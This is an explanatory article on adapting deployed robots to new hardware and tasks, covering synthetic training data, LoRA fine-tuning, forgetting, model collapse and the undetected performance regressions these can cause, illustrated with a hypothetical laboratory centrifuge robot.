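# Adapting deployed robots to new devices and tasks: synthetic training data, lightweight fine-tuning and undetected loss of performance

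## What changes when a robot already in service is adapted?

An embodied AI system senses and acts on the physical world through a robot, vehicle, instrument or other device. Examples include a warehouse arm that sorts parcels and a bench robot that carries samples between laboratory instruments. Developers usually build and test such a system for particular hardware and a known set of tasks before it enters service. If the owner later buys a different gripper, moves the shelves or wants it to do a task nobody had planned for, an engineer has to adapt a machine that people already rely on.

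Feng, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Self-evolving Embodied AI*, describe existing systems as working with fixed bodies, given tasks and fairly static surroundings. They propose robots that would revise their own memory, goals, models and even hardware as conditions change. They call this a vision, since no existing system does all of it. In ordinary practice, engineers decide on a change, make it and release a new version. Such changes will probably still be needed in future. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) argues that everyday surroundings vary so much that a deployed robot will eventually meet situations it handles badly, however broad its training data.

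### The parts of a deployed system

Suppose someone asks a robot to heat a sample. A planner, often a language model, turns the request into an ordered list of steps or device commands. An action policy takes camera images, the robot's state (its joint angles, for example) and the instruction for the current step, and outputs movement targets. The device interface includes the controller that turns these targets into motor commands, and it also passes commands such as "heater on" to instruments. A safety layer checks proposed actions against set limits, such as a maximum speed, a maximum force or a forbidden zone, and changes or blocks any that break them.

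*Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025) distinguishes planners from policies by their output. A planner produces structured guidance, while a policy produces motion commands that a controller can execute. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which developers build on a model pretrained on images and text. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) requires a VLA to generate control commands directly, so a language model that only selects from a set of predefined skills counts as a planner.

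The effects of an update depend partly on how the planner and the policy are connected. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) describes a system with two separately fine-tuned models. A small vision-language model, the planner, breaks a request into short instructions, and a compact VLA, the policy, turns each instruction into an eight-step movement. The VLA is trained on correct instructions from the dataset, but in deployment it receives whatever the planner writes. Retraining only the planner could therefore change how the arm moves, because it changes the policy's input. Other systems use one model for both stages. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, cite π0.5, a VLA that first predicts a subtask in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates the movements itself. Fine-tuning the weights that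 both stages share can alter both.

An update may change any of the four parts. The planner may get a new prompt, a longer list of commands or new weights, and the action policy usually gets new weights. In the device interface, engineers may change drivers, units or calibration. They have good reason to leave the safety layer alone, so that its limits stay the same while everything above it changes. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed this way, with a fixed planner, replaceable, versioned skill modules and a fixed set of safety limits. But having a safety layer does not ensure that it works well. In the paper's six simulated tasks, the layer discarded so many actions that the robot completed none of the tasks.

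Some faults can be corrected without changing the model's weights. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in a monograph also called *Physical AI*, recommends matching the update to the type of mismatch. Moving a camera mainly affects calibration and image processing. A gripper with more joints changes which grasps are possible and the form movement commands must take, while a heavier load changes how the arm responds to those commands. The team applies similar reasoning to errors during operation. One failed grasp may only mean that the robot misjudged the contact, repeated slipping may justify measuring friction again, and systematic errors across many conditions may require another round of training.

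### Training, demonstrations and success rates

Training adjusts a model's numerical parameters, or weights, until its outputs fit a set of examples. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on a much smaller dataset. For an action policy, the examples are mostly demonstrations, which record the images, robot state and movements at each moment of a task. Demonstrations can be produced by a person steering the robot remotely or by a program in simulation.

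An episode, also called a rollout or trial, is one attempt at a task, from a starting arrangement to success, failure or a time limit. The success rate is the share of episodes that meet a stated criterion.

In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, Cowling (2026) trained four policies on the same 50 remotely steered demonstrations to make a real, inexpensive six-joint arm pick up a green ball and put it in a basket while ignoring two red ones. An attempt succeeded if the green ball was in the basket within 30 seconds. Each policy made ten attempts in normal light, and together they succeeded in 20 of 40.

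Ten episodes give only a rough estimate of a policy's success rate. Because of an operator error, Cowling ran one policy's block of ten episodes twice, ten minutes apart and in similar low light. The policy scored seven out of ten both times, but the outcomes matched at only six of the ten ball positions, about what chance would give. He calculated that comparing blocks of this size would detect a true fall in success rate from 70% to 40% only about 12% of the time.

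Training is separate from execution. Gao and colleagues explain that while a robot works, new images change its next action and its memory may store new records, but its parameters can stay the same. Qin and colleagues make a related distinction between editing an agent's prompt, tools or context and retraining it. Both can change what the robot does, but an engineer can read an edited prompt beside the old one, whereas retraining alters a large set of numbers that nobody can usefully compare by eye.

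### What testing before release establishes

Validated behaviour is what testers observed one version of a system do before its release, on stated tasks, with stated hardware and under stated conditions. A hypothetical example is that version 3, with the two-finger gripper and the cameras in their marked positions, moved capped tubes from rack to tray in 46 of 50 trials. "The robot can handle tubes" is too vague to qualify. If the version, the gripper or the camera positions change, the robot may work just as well, but the old trials cannot establish that.

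Even small differences in camera position between training and deployment can degrade performance significantly, according to *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025).

A version also includes more than a file of weights. The Shanghai team says engineers should hand over the robot and controller configuration, the agreed meaning of inputs and outputs, the statistics that scale them, and the calibration. The same list of numbers can produce different movements on two robots, so a wrong scaling file could degrade a policy's performance even if its weights haven't changed. Gao and colleagues note that new weights need validation before release, and that releasing them does not by itself activate them on a robot, so the version on the release sheet may differ from the one running on the arm.

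### Four ways to depart from what the tests showed

Behavioural drift is a departure from validated behaviour that an update causes, whether or not it does harm. For example, an arm that used to lift a rack straight up might swing it slightly to the left after fine-tuning. The arm still delivers every rack, but its behaviour has drifted, and the change could cause a collision if someone later puts a lamp where the rack now swings.

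In an environment shift, the robot system stays the same but its surroundings change. Cowling cut the light in his room by a factor of 11.5 and ran the same four policies again. They succeeded in 19 of 40 attempts, against 20 before, and the data were compatible with anything from a 23-point fall to a 19-point rise. The likely reason for the similar result is that the cameras' automatic exposure made up for most of the darkness. The front camera's images were only 3% dimmer, so the test does not show whether the policies can cope with dark images. Images can also change when the room does not, because camera settings can reset without notice when someone reconnects a camera.

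Other shifts do reduce performance. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a simulated benchmark that alters the scene while the robot is working, found that moving the target object caused the largest performance loss for 11 of 14 policies. Wear is another such shift. Touch sensors can drift after heavy pressure, and the Shanghai team treats their recalibration as maintenance, separate from model updates. Retraining a policy around a faulty sensor may only hide the fault.

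A regression is something the old version did correctly and the new version does not. The Shanghai team measures the average effect of an update on the robot bodies that a model already supported as

$$\Delta_{\text{ret}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{e=1}^{n}\left[SR_{\text{after}}(e) - SR_{\text{before}}(e)\right]$$

where *n* is the number of those bodies and *SR* the success rate on each, with the same tasks and criteria before and after. A negative value means that the old bodies do worse on average. The team also asks for each result separately and gives a hypothetical case of why: a fleet's average can improve while robots with one particular revision of the gripper get worse.

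Silent degradation is a regression that the tests and alarms in use do not reveal. In simulation, Qin and colleagues deliberately deployed 12 degraded skill versions behind a detector for dips in performance. The detector caught nine. The three misses all came from one random seed (one repetition of the experiment with its own random starting values), so the result is better evidence that detection can be uneven than of a general miss rate.

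Drift caused by an update and a shift in the environment need different remedies. A worse update needs to be corrected or rolled back, while a loose camera needs to be tightened. The date the trouble began is weak evidence of the cause. Qin and colleagues point out that knowing which version was running when behaviour changed does not prove that the version caused the change, since the surroundings and measurement noise also change. Running the old and new versions under the same present conditions is more informative. If both now fail, the likely cause is the environment or the hardware; if only the new one fails, the likely cause is the update. This check is harder when the hardware itself has changed, because the old version may not work with it.

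### Why skills change on different schedules

A robot in service has many skills, which are retrained at different times and for different reasons. Qin and colleagues give three examples: a grasping model when the robot gets a new gripper, a navigation system when someone remaps the site, and an inspection routine when the operator adds a new class of defect. Each update has its own training data and date, and each can go wrong.

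Retraining all three skills together would delay the most urgent change until the slowest was ready. Retraining them separately avoids that delay, but three skills, each in an old or a new version, can be combined in eight ways. Testing the new grasping model alone covers only part of what happens when it uses the new map.

One advantage of separate modules, as in the design of Qin and colleagues, is that each skill has its own parameters, so retraining one leaves the weights of the others unchanged. A single VLA that performs every skill lacks this protection because its skills share parameters. In either design, a retrained skill comes with no record of how its behavior changed. Engineers judge it by running it many times and counting successes, and Qin and colleagues warn that it "can regress silently".

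### An invented laboratory robot

A hypothetical laboratory robot has one arm on a bench, a two-finger gripper and two cameras. Its planner is a language model and its action policy is a VLA. Its developers validated it on 20 tasks, such as moving tube racks, pouring between beakers and pressing the button of a heating plate, and recorded a success rate for each. The laboratory then buys a centrifuge, which spins tubes to separate their contents, and fits the robot with a gripper whose longer fingers can reach inside it. The robot must now open the lid, load the tubes so that they balance, close the lid and start the run.

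**Generating examples.** Our invented engineers have few recordings to draw on. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *LabVLA* that existing robot datasets rarely include centrifuges or pipettes, and that collecting such data in real laboratories is expensive. Their software works in simulation instead. It writes a procedure as an ordered list of small skills (pick, pour, place, press), keeps gripper and camera settings in a separate robot profile, and saves only the attempts that pass its success checks. The engineers do much the same for the centrifuge, but an attempt that passes in simulation may not be right with real tubes and a real lid.

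**Fine-tuning.** They train the action policy on the new examples with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. They also fine-tune the planner to put the centrifuge steps in order. Nobody yet knows how much the 20 old tasks depend on behaviour that these corrections alter.

**Testing.** The developers test the centrifuge task first, since the laboratory asked for it. Deciding which of the 20 old tasks to rerun, and how many times, is harder because they were all validated with a gripper that is no longer on the arm. A better average could hide a negative flip, a single test case that passed before the update and fails after it. The developers must also check whether the robot still stops when it should, and whether safety limits measured for short fingers suit long ones.

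The laboratory needs a release gate, a rule that admits the new version only if it passes set tests. Somebody has to choose those tests and decide how much loss on an old task is acceptable in exchange for a robot that can use the centrifuge. They also have to work out what a rollback to the earlier version would restore, since that version has no test record with the new gripper.

**Monitoring.** Back at work, the robot runs under a runtime monitor, software that raises an alarm when the robot is failing or about to fail. A month later, the robot is dropping slightly more tubes than before. Its finger pads have worn a little, and its policy is new. The staff need to know which of these caused the increase, and whether the monitor would have alerted them to it if nobody had been counting the tubes.

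## How are synthetic workflows made, and what errors do they carry?

The engineers with the new centrifuge generated most of their training examples automatically. Each example is a synthetic workflow, a task carried out step by step through device commands, robot movements or both. A planner can learn from traces, which contain a request, the commands that carry it out and the results they return. Demonstrations for an action policy are harder to generate because their images and movements have to suit a particular arm, gripper and camera.

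### Commands for a planner

*Ludi0.1* (Chung, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that takes spoken requests, such as fetching a drink for someone in another room. Its planner has six tools, which let it speak, look up a map of named places, walk to one of them, check whether an object is within reach, start a manipulation policy, or wait. The team, at Ludo Robotics, fine-tuned this planner on 14,432 synthetic traces.

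To make a trace, a program first combines a task, some objects and an event, such as an interruption or a user who changes her mind. A state machine, which is a program that moves between defined situations by fixed rules, then sets every tool call with its arguments and result. After that, a teacher, which is a model whose output is used to train another, writes what the user says, what the robot answers and the reasoning in between. Automatic rules and a language-model judge check each turn, and the system rejects any turn that still fails after two revisions. Image generators and a simulator produce the pictures of the room.

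This method stops the teacher from inventing commands. Chung and colleagues say it guarantees correct tool calls, which is true as long as the state machine describes the robot accurately. A wrong rule would put the same mistake into every trace that used it.

The team tested the planner on 28 scenarios in simulated homes, with a scripted user. After fine-tuning, a model with 4 billion parameters completed 17 scenarios, up from 10, and one with 9 billion completed 20, up from 11. GPT-5.6, a much stronger general model, completed 26 with an optimised prompt. In most of the remaining failures, the planner picked the right object but located the hand-off point imprecisely. The team taught the arm to move using recordings of a person steering the real robot, not the synthetic traces.

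In *AgentFlux*, Kadekodi, Jin and colleagues (2025) let the teacher choose the commands as well. They used software tools for handling files, projects and notes, not robots. For each tool, GPT-5-mini wrote 1,000 requests that would need it, then carried them out. The team logged its calls and treated them as the correct answers. They used these logs to train one LoRA adapter to choose the tool and a separate adapter for each tool to fill in the arguments.

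The test used 50 file-handling tasks built with MCP-Bench, an outside benchmark, and another model judged what share of the expected tool results each system produced. Fine-tuning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 16% to 61.5%. A single adapter trained on the same examples reached only 39%, so the gain came partly from dividing the work between adapters.

### Protocols for a laboratory

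RoboGenesis, the simulation software that Ren and colleagues built for laboratory robots, generates the surroundings as well as the task. It turns a written description of an object into a picture and the picture into a 3D model, then adds a mass, a friction value and a collision shape. The team made 2,947 objects this way. A second program arranges them into rooms and runs ten checks on each room, such as whether objects overlap and whether the robot has space to move. The team kept 10,000 rooms.

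A language-model agent next drafts the protocol's list of small skills. A validator checks this plan for objects the arm cannot reach and for crowded places where the arm would have to put something down. If the plan scores badly, the agent gets one more try before a person reviews the result.

The software then varies the approved workflow. It rewords the instruction and can change the room layout, lighting, camera position, clutter, object positions and the particular beaker or flask. The roles in the workflow, such as the source beaker, stay the same. Before the software saves an episode, a separate checker tests each skill, using grasp stability for a pick and object position for a placement. A contact monitor also rejects any step with a forbidden collision, even if the step otherwise succeeded.

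Ren and colleagues tested their policy, LabVLA, on six tasks in LabUtopia, a simulated laboratory benchmark, with 120 episodes per task. LabVLA succeeded in 71.1% of episodes on average, compared with 63.3% for the next best policy, but in only 43.3% of pouring episodes. Fine-tuning X-VLA, a policy from another group, on the generated examples tested the data more directly. X-VLA's average success rate on five of the tasks rose from 49.3% to 64.3%, and from 43.7% to 63.0% when the test scenes differed from those in training.

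The results from a real arm are harder to interpret because they show little about how much the simulated data contributed. LabVLA succeeded in 86.5% of attempts at four bench tasks when the bench was clear and the objects were in familiar positions, and in 74.0% with clutter and unfamiliar positions. Each figure averages 50 attempts per task. But the team had also collected 50 demonstrations of each task for this experiment, and two policies from other developers scored 87.0% and 85.0% in the easier condition.

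### Movements copied in a simulator

NVIDIA generated movements on a larger scale for GR00T N1, its VLA for humanoid robots. As *GR00T N1* (2025) explains, a person first steers a simulated robot through a few dozen demonstrations. Software called DexMimicGen cuts each one into segments that involve a single object, places the object somewhere new and shifts the recorded hand movement to match:

$$T'_{\text{hand}} = T'_{\text{object}}\,T_{\text{object}}^{-1}\,T_{\text{hand}}$$

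Each *T* stands for a position and orientation, and the prime marks the new scene. The formula keeps the hand where it was relative to the object. If the cup moves ten centimetres to the left, so does the grasp. The software fills the gaps between segments with smooth movements, replays the sequence in the simulator and keeps it if the task succeeds. In 11 hours, this produced 780,000 trajectories, or recorded movements, equivalent to 6,500 hours of human demonstration. They cover many more object positions than the original recordings, but the ways of grasping still come from a few dozen demonstrations.

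NVIDIA's post *Building a Synthetic Motion Generation Pipeline for Humanoid Robot Learning* (2025) reports that adding synthetic data improved GR00T N1's performance by 40% over real data alone. This figure is widely repeated, but the post does not name the tasks, give the number of trials, or say whether 40% means percentage points or a relative improvement. Its only detailed result is for a simulated arm, which stacked objects successfully in 84% of 50 trials after training on 1,000 generated demonstrations.

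Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give a better documented estimate in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*. They chose three real tasks each for a kitchen arm and a humanoid, and collected 50 human demonstrations per task for the arm and 20 for the humanoid. Policies trained on both these and simulated demonstrations did 38% better on average on the real robots than policies trained on the real demonstrations alone.

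### Movements inferred from generated video

Simulators struggle with cloth, liquids and other materials that change shape. *DreamGen* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a video-generating model instead of a simulator. The model is first fine-tuned on recordings of the target robot, so that the arm in its videos moves roughly as the real one can. Given a photograph of a scene and an instruction, the model then generates a video of the robot doing the task.

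A video contains no motion commands, so the team trains an inverse dynamics model to estimate them. The model takes two frames and estimates the movements that would lead from one to the other. It learns from the real recordings, where the movements are known. The team then trains the policy on the generated images and the estimated movements.

Jang and colleagues tested the method on nine real-world tasks with three robots, most with only 10 to 13 real recordings each. Adding generated videos raised the average success rate from 37% to 46.4% on a humanoid, from 23% to 37% on a Franka arm and from 21% to 45.5% on a cheap SO-100 arm. In another experiment, the humanoid's real recordings showed only picking and placing. The team generated 50 videos for each of 14 new actions, such as opening a microwave, and the average score rose from 11.2% to 43.2%. Some of that score is partial credit, since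 picking up the bottle counted as half a success in the pouring task.

Generated videos produced a smaller gain in *GR00T N1*, averaging 5.8 percentage points across eight tasks with a real humanoid. At about ten attempts per task, that is four or five extra successes in total, and the researchers call the results preliminary. Generating the videos also takes a lot of computing. Jang and colleagues needed 1,500 graphics processors for 54 hours to generate one large dataset.

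### Mistakes copied from the teacher

A well-formed command can still make a device do the wrong thing. For example, it may give a temperature in the wrong unit, or use "stop" to switch off a motor when "stop" only pauses it. If a teacher model makes such errors in the training data, the student model learns them as correct answers.

Test results from Kadekodi and colleagues cast doubt on their view that GPT-5-mini performs poorly only rarely in their training examples. On held-out requests from the same generator, GPT-5-mini scored 67.4% with the file tools, 60.2% with the project tools and 87.0% with the note tools. If it did no better on the training requests, many of the "correct" answers were incomplete or wrong. The fine-tuned model scored 66.4%, 55.8% and 87.2% on the same tests. Copying GPT-5-mini would produce such similar scores, although both models may also have struggled with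 the same difficult requests. On the MCP-Bench file tasks, GPT-5-mini did much better than the fine-tuned model, scoring 88.4% against 61.5%.

No comparable measurement seems to exist for physical devices. The state machine of Chung and colleagues removes this source of error from the commands, but correctness then depends on whoever writes the rules. Their control software also rejects malformed calls while the robot is working, but it would not stop a well-formed command with a wrong number.

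### Physics and sensors that differ from the real device

Maddukuri and colleagues list many ways a simulation can differ from the real setting, including camera position, lighting, friction, the mass of objects and the settings of the robot's controller. Yet their policies improved even when the simulated data differed noticeably from the real data, which suggests that imperfect simulation can be useful for training, at least when combined with real demonstrations.

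Simulation is less reliable as a test. Chung and colleagues built a simulated copy of their robot to compare policies and adjusted it to match recordings of the real machine. This reduced the error in the simulated hand's joint angles from about 7.6 degrees to 2.5 and brought the fingertips to within 13 millimetres of their correct positions. Even then, the policy that did better in simulation was not always better on the robot. The team used the simulator to discard weak candidates and tested the promising ones on the robot.

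Some differences between simulation and reality come from shortcuts in the generator. RoboGenesis represents liquid as a coloured shape inside a container and moves the shape to the second container once the pouring step succeeds. This shows which beaker is full but gives a policy little chance to learn what a spill looks like. In the stacking test that NVIDIA describes, the policy received the objects' relative positions directly, whereas a real robot would usually have to estimate them from images.

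Generated video contains no readings from the robot's joints, so Jang and colleagues fill that part of the policy's input with zeros. They saw no harm from this in preliminary experiments. The physics in the video can also be wrong. They scored four fine-tuned video models for physical plausibility on a scale of 0 to 100, and none exceeded 73 on any test set. These scores are uncertain because the models that graded the videos sometimes hallucinated.

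### What a success filter lets through

Filtering by success removes the most obvious failures, but a demonstration can reach the right end state in a bad way. An arm may drag a tube against the side of a rack before the tube drops into place, or hold a beaker so close to its rim that it would slip if the glass were slightly wetter. A policy trained on these demonstrations learns the bad technique too.

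How many errors get through depends on what the filter checks. DexMimicGen checks whether the task has succeeded at the end of the sequence. *GR00T N1* filtered generated videos by giving a language model eight frames from each and asking whether the robot had followed the instruction. This check would miss a brief knock between two of those frames. RoboGenesis is stricter because its contact monitor can reject a successful step, but someone must first decide which contacts to forbid. The monitor would miss a tube being squeezed too hard, because that involves no forbidden contact.

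Fragile successes are easier to find if the software records how narrowly each attempt passed. RoboGenesis can store measurements such as how far an object was lifted or how much it tilted, so engineers could discard attempts that barely passed. The way the filters work lets some unsafe or fragile demonstrations through, but none of these projects reports how many it saved, and there appears to be no published count elsewhere.

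### Missing cases and crowded-out skills

The same filters can make a dataset too easy. Ren and colleagues report that over 75% of collection attempts succeed even for workflows of more than 20 steps. The software discards the failed attempts, which probably include a disproportionate number of awkward grasps and crowded benches. A dataset of only smooth successes also contains few examples of a robot recovering from a mistake.

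A guide from Liquid AI, a developer of small language models, describes how to build a home assistant that turns requests into commands for lights, doors and heating. Its model must call a special tool when a request is unclear, such as "Turn it on" with no device named, or asks for something the devices cannot do. Fine-tuning on 500 synthetic examples raised the model's score on a 100-task test from 28 to 47, but it did not improve at rejecting such requests.

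Liquid AI attributes this to a shortage of rejection examples and recommends generating more, though it gives no result for a second round. Its filter may also have contributed, because it kept an example only if an existing agent responded with the expected command, which would tend to remove the requests that agents find hard. Designers can deliberately include unusual events, as Chung and colleagues did with interruptions and changes of mind, but only those they have thought of.

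Training examples for a new device can also include too few examples of old skills. The clearest case in these sources involves real recordings. Before task-specific fine-tuning, a robot running GR00T N1 could pick up an apple on its left side with its left hand, pass it to its right hand and put it in a basket. NVIDIA then fine-tuned the model on recordings in which the robot used only its right hand. *GR00T N1* reports that the new version failed at the same task because it had lost the handover. The paper doesn't give the number of trials, so this one lost skill can't be used to estimate how often such losses occur.

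The proportions of the training mixture matter here. Maddukuri and colleagues write the quantity that training minimises as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}(D_{\text{sim}}) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(D_{\text{real}})$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the policy's movements are from those in a dataset, and α is the probability of drawing an example from simulation. One of their simulated datasets has 72,000 demonstrations, beside 50 real ones for a kitchen task. Drawing from the combined pile at random would select a real demonstration only about once in 1,400 draws. The team therefore sets α separately, and says that the choice is crucial to performance. The same arithmetic applies to old and new devices. No value of α helps an old skill whose examples are missing from both datasets.

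### Training on a model's own output

Synthetic data also carries a risk of model collapse, in which models get worse as each new one learns from the output of the last. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a new training set, trained the next model on that set and repeated the process. Later models became worse at predicting the original text.

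Rare cases tend to disappear first because a random sample can miss them entirely. If a case makes up a fraction *p* of what a model generates, a random sample of *n* examples will contain none of it with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a case that occurs once in 1,000 examples, a sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of missing it. If that happens, the next model has no examples of the case to learn from, and later samples cannot bring it back.

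Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the damage depends on throwing the earlier data away. In a simplified mathematical model, they showed that error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each synthetic dataset replaces the last. If the original data and all later datasets stay in the mixture, the error after *n* rounds is instead the first-round error multiplied by

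$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}$$

This sum never exceeds about 1.64. In their experiments with generators of text, images and molecules, accumulating data also prevented the collapse. Shumailov and colleagues had found much less deterioration when they kept a tenth of the original data.

Neither group used robot data, and neither result seems to have been tested directly on robot demonstrations. The robot projects described above mostly generate data once and mix it with real recordings, which is closer to the safer arrangement. For example, *GR00T N1* describes drawing real and generated examples equally often during fine-tuning. Its successor, GR00T N1.5, also learned from a mixture of real, simulated and video-generated data, according to *How to train generalist robots with NVIDIA's research workflows and foundation models* (Doherty, 2025).

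Repeated rounds of training on model output are still likely. Chung and colleagues plan to train their next model on interactions recorded by the current one, and other researchers have robots generate demonstrations of their old skills for later training. Unlike the text in the collapse experiments, robot recordings get part of their content from the physical world. If a robot drops a can, the recording shows the drop even if the model didn't predict it. This may slow the loss of information, but only if the success filter keeps recordings of such failures.

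### The centrifuge examples

The invented engineers ask a language model to write planner traces for their centrifuge. Laboratory protocols often give the force on the sample as a multiple of gravity, while the machine's display may expect revolutions per minute. The two are related by

$$F = 1.118 \times 10^{-5}\, r N^2$$

where *F* is the force in multiples of gravity, *r* the distance from the axis in centimetres and *N* the speed in revolutions per minute. With a radius of 10 centimetres, a protocol that calls for 3,000 times gravity needs about 5,200 revolutions per minute. If the teacher enters 3,000 as the speed, the samples receive about a third of the intended force. The command is valid, the machine runs and the tubes come out looking nearly right. A state machine with the correct conversion would prevent this, provided that an engineer checked it against the manual for this centrifuge.

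The engineers use software like RoboGenesis for the movements. It already has skills for opening, closing, picking, placing and pressing, but Ren and colleagues list centrifuges among the precision instruments that LabVLA cannot yet operate competently. The engineers have to model the lid and the rotor themselves. If the simulated latch closes too easily, the robot will learn to push too gently. After careful adjustment, Chung and colleagues could reduce the fingertip error only to 13 millimetres, about the width of a small sample tube.

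The engineers also have to write the success checker. If it checks only that every tube is in a slot, the lid is shut and the run has started, it would pass two tubes in neighbouring slots, although they should sit opposite each other to balance the rotor. The simulated rotor would not shake unless somebody had modelled its vibration. The checker could also pass an attempt in which the robot's long fingers scraped the rotor on the way out, if the engineers had allowed contact with the rotor so that the robot could load it.

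Most of the data would be smooth runs with an even number of tubes. A good set of examples would also include runs with an odd number, which need an extra balancing tube, runs where the lid fails to latch, and requests to open the machine while the rotor is still turning. The correct response to such a request is to refuse and explain, as with the unclear requests that Liquid AI's model failed to reject.

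Finally, the engineers must decide how much of the old data to include. With 10,000 centrifuge examples and 50 recordings of each of the 20 old tasks, drawing at random would select an old task about 9% of the time. Drawing old and new examples equally often would raise that to 50%, or 2.5% for each old task. The engineers should also keep the original recordings in any later round of generation, although all of them show the short-fingered gripper that the robot no longer has.

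## What does lightweight fine-tuning change, and what does new hardware add?

Once the examples are ready, the engineers have to decide how much of the action policy to retrain. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which requires a data-centre graphics processor for a policy with three billion weights. Many engineers therefore prefer lightweight fine-tuning, which adjusts far fewer weights. New hardware also requires changes to the settings that turn the model's output into motion, which are separate from the weights.

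### The arithmetic of LoRA

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the most common lightweight method for use with language models. A neural network consists largely of layers that multiply a list of numbers, *x*, by a matrix of weights, *W*. LoRA freezes *W* and adds a correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

For a *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The engineer chooses the rank *r*, which is usually small, and the constant α, which sets the strength of the correction. Training changes only *A* and *B*. Hu and colleagues fill *A* with random numbers and *B* with zeros, so the correction is zero at first and the model initially behaves as before.

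The saving comes from the narrow shapes of *A* and *B*. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 contains 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, the engineers train

$$16 \times (4096 + 4096) = 131{,}072$$

parameters, which is 0.78% of that number. Files shrink too. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues needed to store only 35 megabytes for each new task instead of 350 gigabytes.

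The share of parameters trained can be much larger for a whole robot policy, because engineers often train some parts in full. In *On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Ferchau, Pommer and Axenie (2026) adapted π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. They applied LoRA at rank 32 to the parts that process language and generate movements, but trained the whole image encoder, which processes camera images. In total, they trained 496 million parameters, or 15% of the model. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) describes a recipe for π0.5 that instead freezes the image encoder and fully trains a few small layers where movements enter and leave the network. A release note that lists only a "LoRA update" therefore leaves out much of what changed.

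### Why few parameters can change a lot

The product *BA* is itself a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so 131,072 trained parameters can alter all 16.8 million weights that the layer uses. A low rank restricts the pattern of the change but sets no limit on its size. The layer's new output is

$$W'x = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}B(Ax)$$

At rank 16, *A* reduces the input to 16 numbers, and *B* turns these into a change in the output. This correction applies to every input that passes through the layer, whether or not it comes from the centrifuge task, unless *BAx* is zero. That is unlikely for images of the old tube-rack task, since they show the same bench and arm.

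In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024) studied how the size of the correction affects forgetting in a simplified mathematical model of a language model. Their analysis suggests that forgetting can begin quite abruptly once the correction passes a certain size, and that the number of layers also matters.

A robot adds feedback, because each movement affects what the cameras see next. Suppose an update makes the hand drift 1 mm to the left at every step, while the policy notices the accumulated offset and removes a tenth of it each time. The offset after each step is then

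$$e_{t+1} = 0.9\,e_t + 1\text{ mm}$$

and it settles at 10 mm. If the update also halves the policy's ability to correct itself, the offset settles at 20 mm. Comparing the old and new policies on the same recorded images might reveal only the first millimetre. The real error could be even larger, since a hand that is off course produces images less like those in the training data.

### What language models showed about forgetting

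*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. After training on 20 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of Python code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of the problems in a programming test, and the best LoRA model solved 22.4%. The LoRA model kept more of its earlier ability, averaging 61.7% on three older tests of common sense and school science, compared with 54.5% for the fully fine-tuned model.

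LoRA's advantage depended on the training material and the rank. After long training on mathematics questions, a rank-256 LoRA model scored 56.7% on the older tests, compared with 55.9% after full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues found that models with higher ranks generally learned more and forgot more.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked inside the weights for an explanation. A method called singular value decomposition breaks a matrix into a set of directions, called singular vectors, each with its own strength. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the strongest existing directions. LoRA often added a strong new direction that resembled none of the originals, which the researchers call an intruder dimension. Formally, a direction $y_j$ in the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if

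$$\max_i \cos(y_j, x_i) < \epsilon$$

where the $x_i$ are the original directions and ε is a chosen threshold of similarity.

When Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the intruders after training, the model recovered some of its ability to predict its original kind of text and lost little performance on the new task. This is good evidence that the intruders cause part of the forgetting. The team also found that some choices of α and learning rate (the size of each training step) made LoRA forget more than full fine-tuning, with nearly the same accuracy on the new task. An engineer who checked only the new task would have no reason to prefer the safer settings. Intruders also built up when the team fine-tuned a model on several tasks in a row, which is how a robot in service would normally learn new tasks.

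Later work still finds substantial forgetting. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), ordinary LoRA caused a large drop in performance on the original material, and adding a penalty for moving away from the original model reduced the drop by about four percentage points.

### LoRA on real and simulated robots

Ferchau and colleagues tested π0 on a UR5e, an industrial arm with six joints. They recorded 200 demonstrations of each of four assembly tasks, such as inserting a bolt or pressing a bearing into its housing, and gave each version of the policy 20 attempts per task. They scored each version by the average share of a task's steps that the robot completed. Full fine-tuning scored 0.76, LoRA at rank 32 scored 0.74, and other LoRA settings scored between 0.65 and 0.72. None of these differences was statistically significant, but each average was uncertain by about 0.07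 or 0.08, so the test could have missed a modest advantage for full fine-tuning. LoRA cut the memory for weights and training records from 36.2 to 10.8 gibibytes, which fits on a consumer graphics card.

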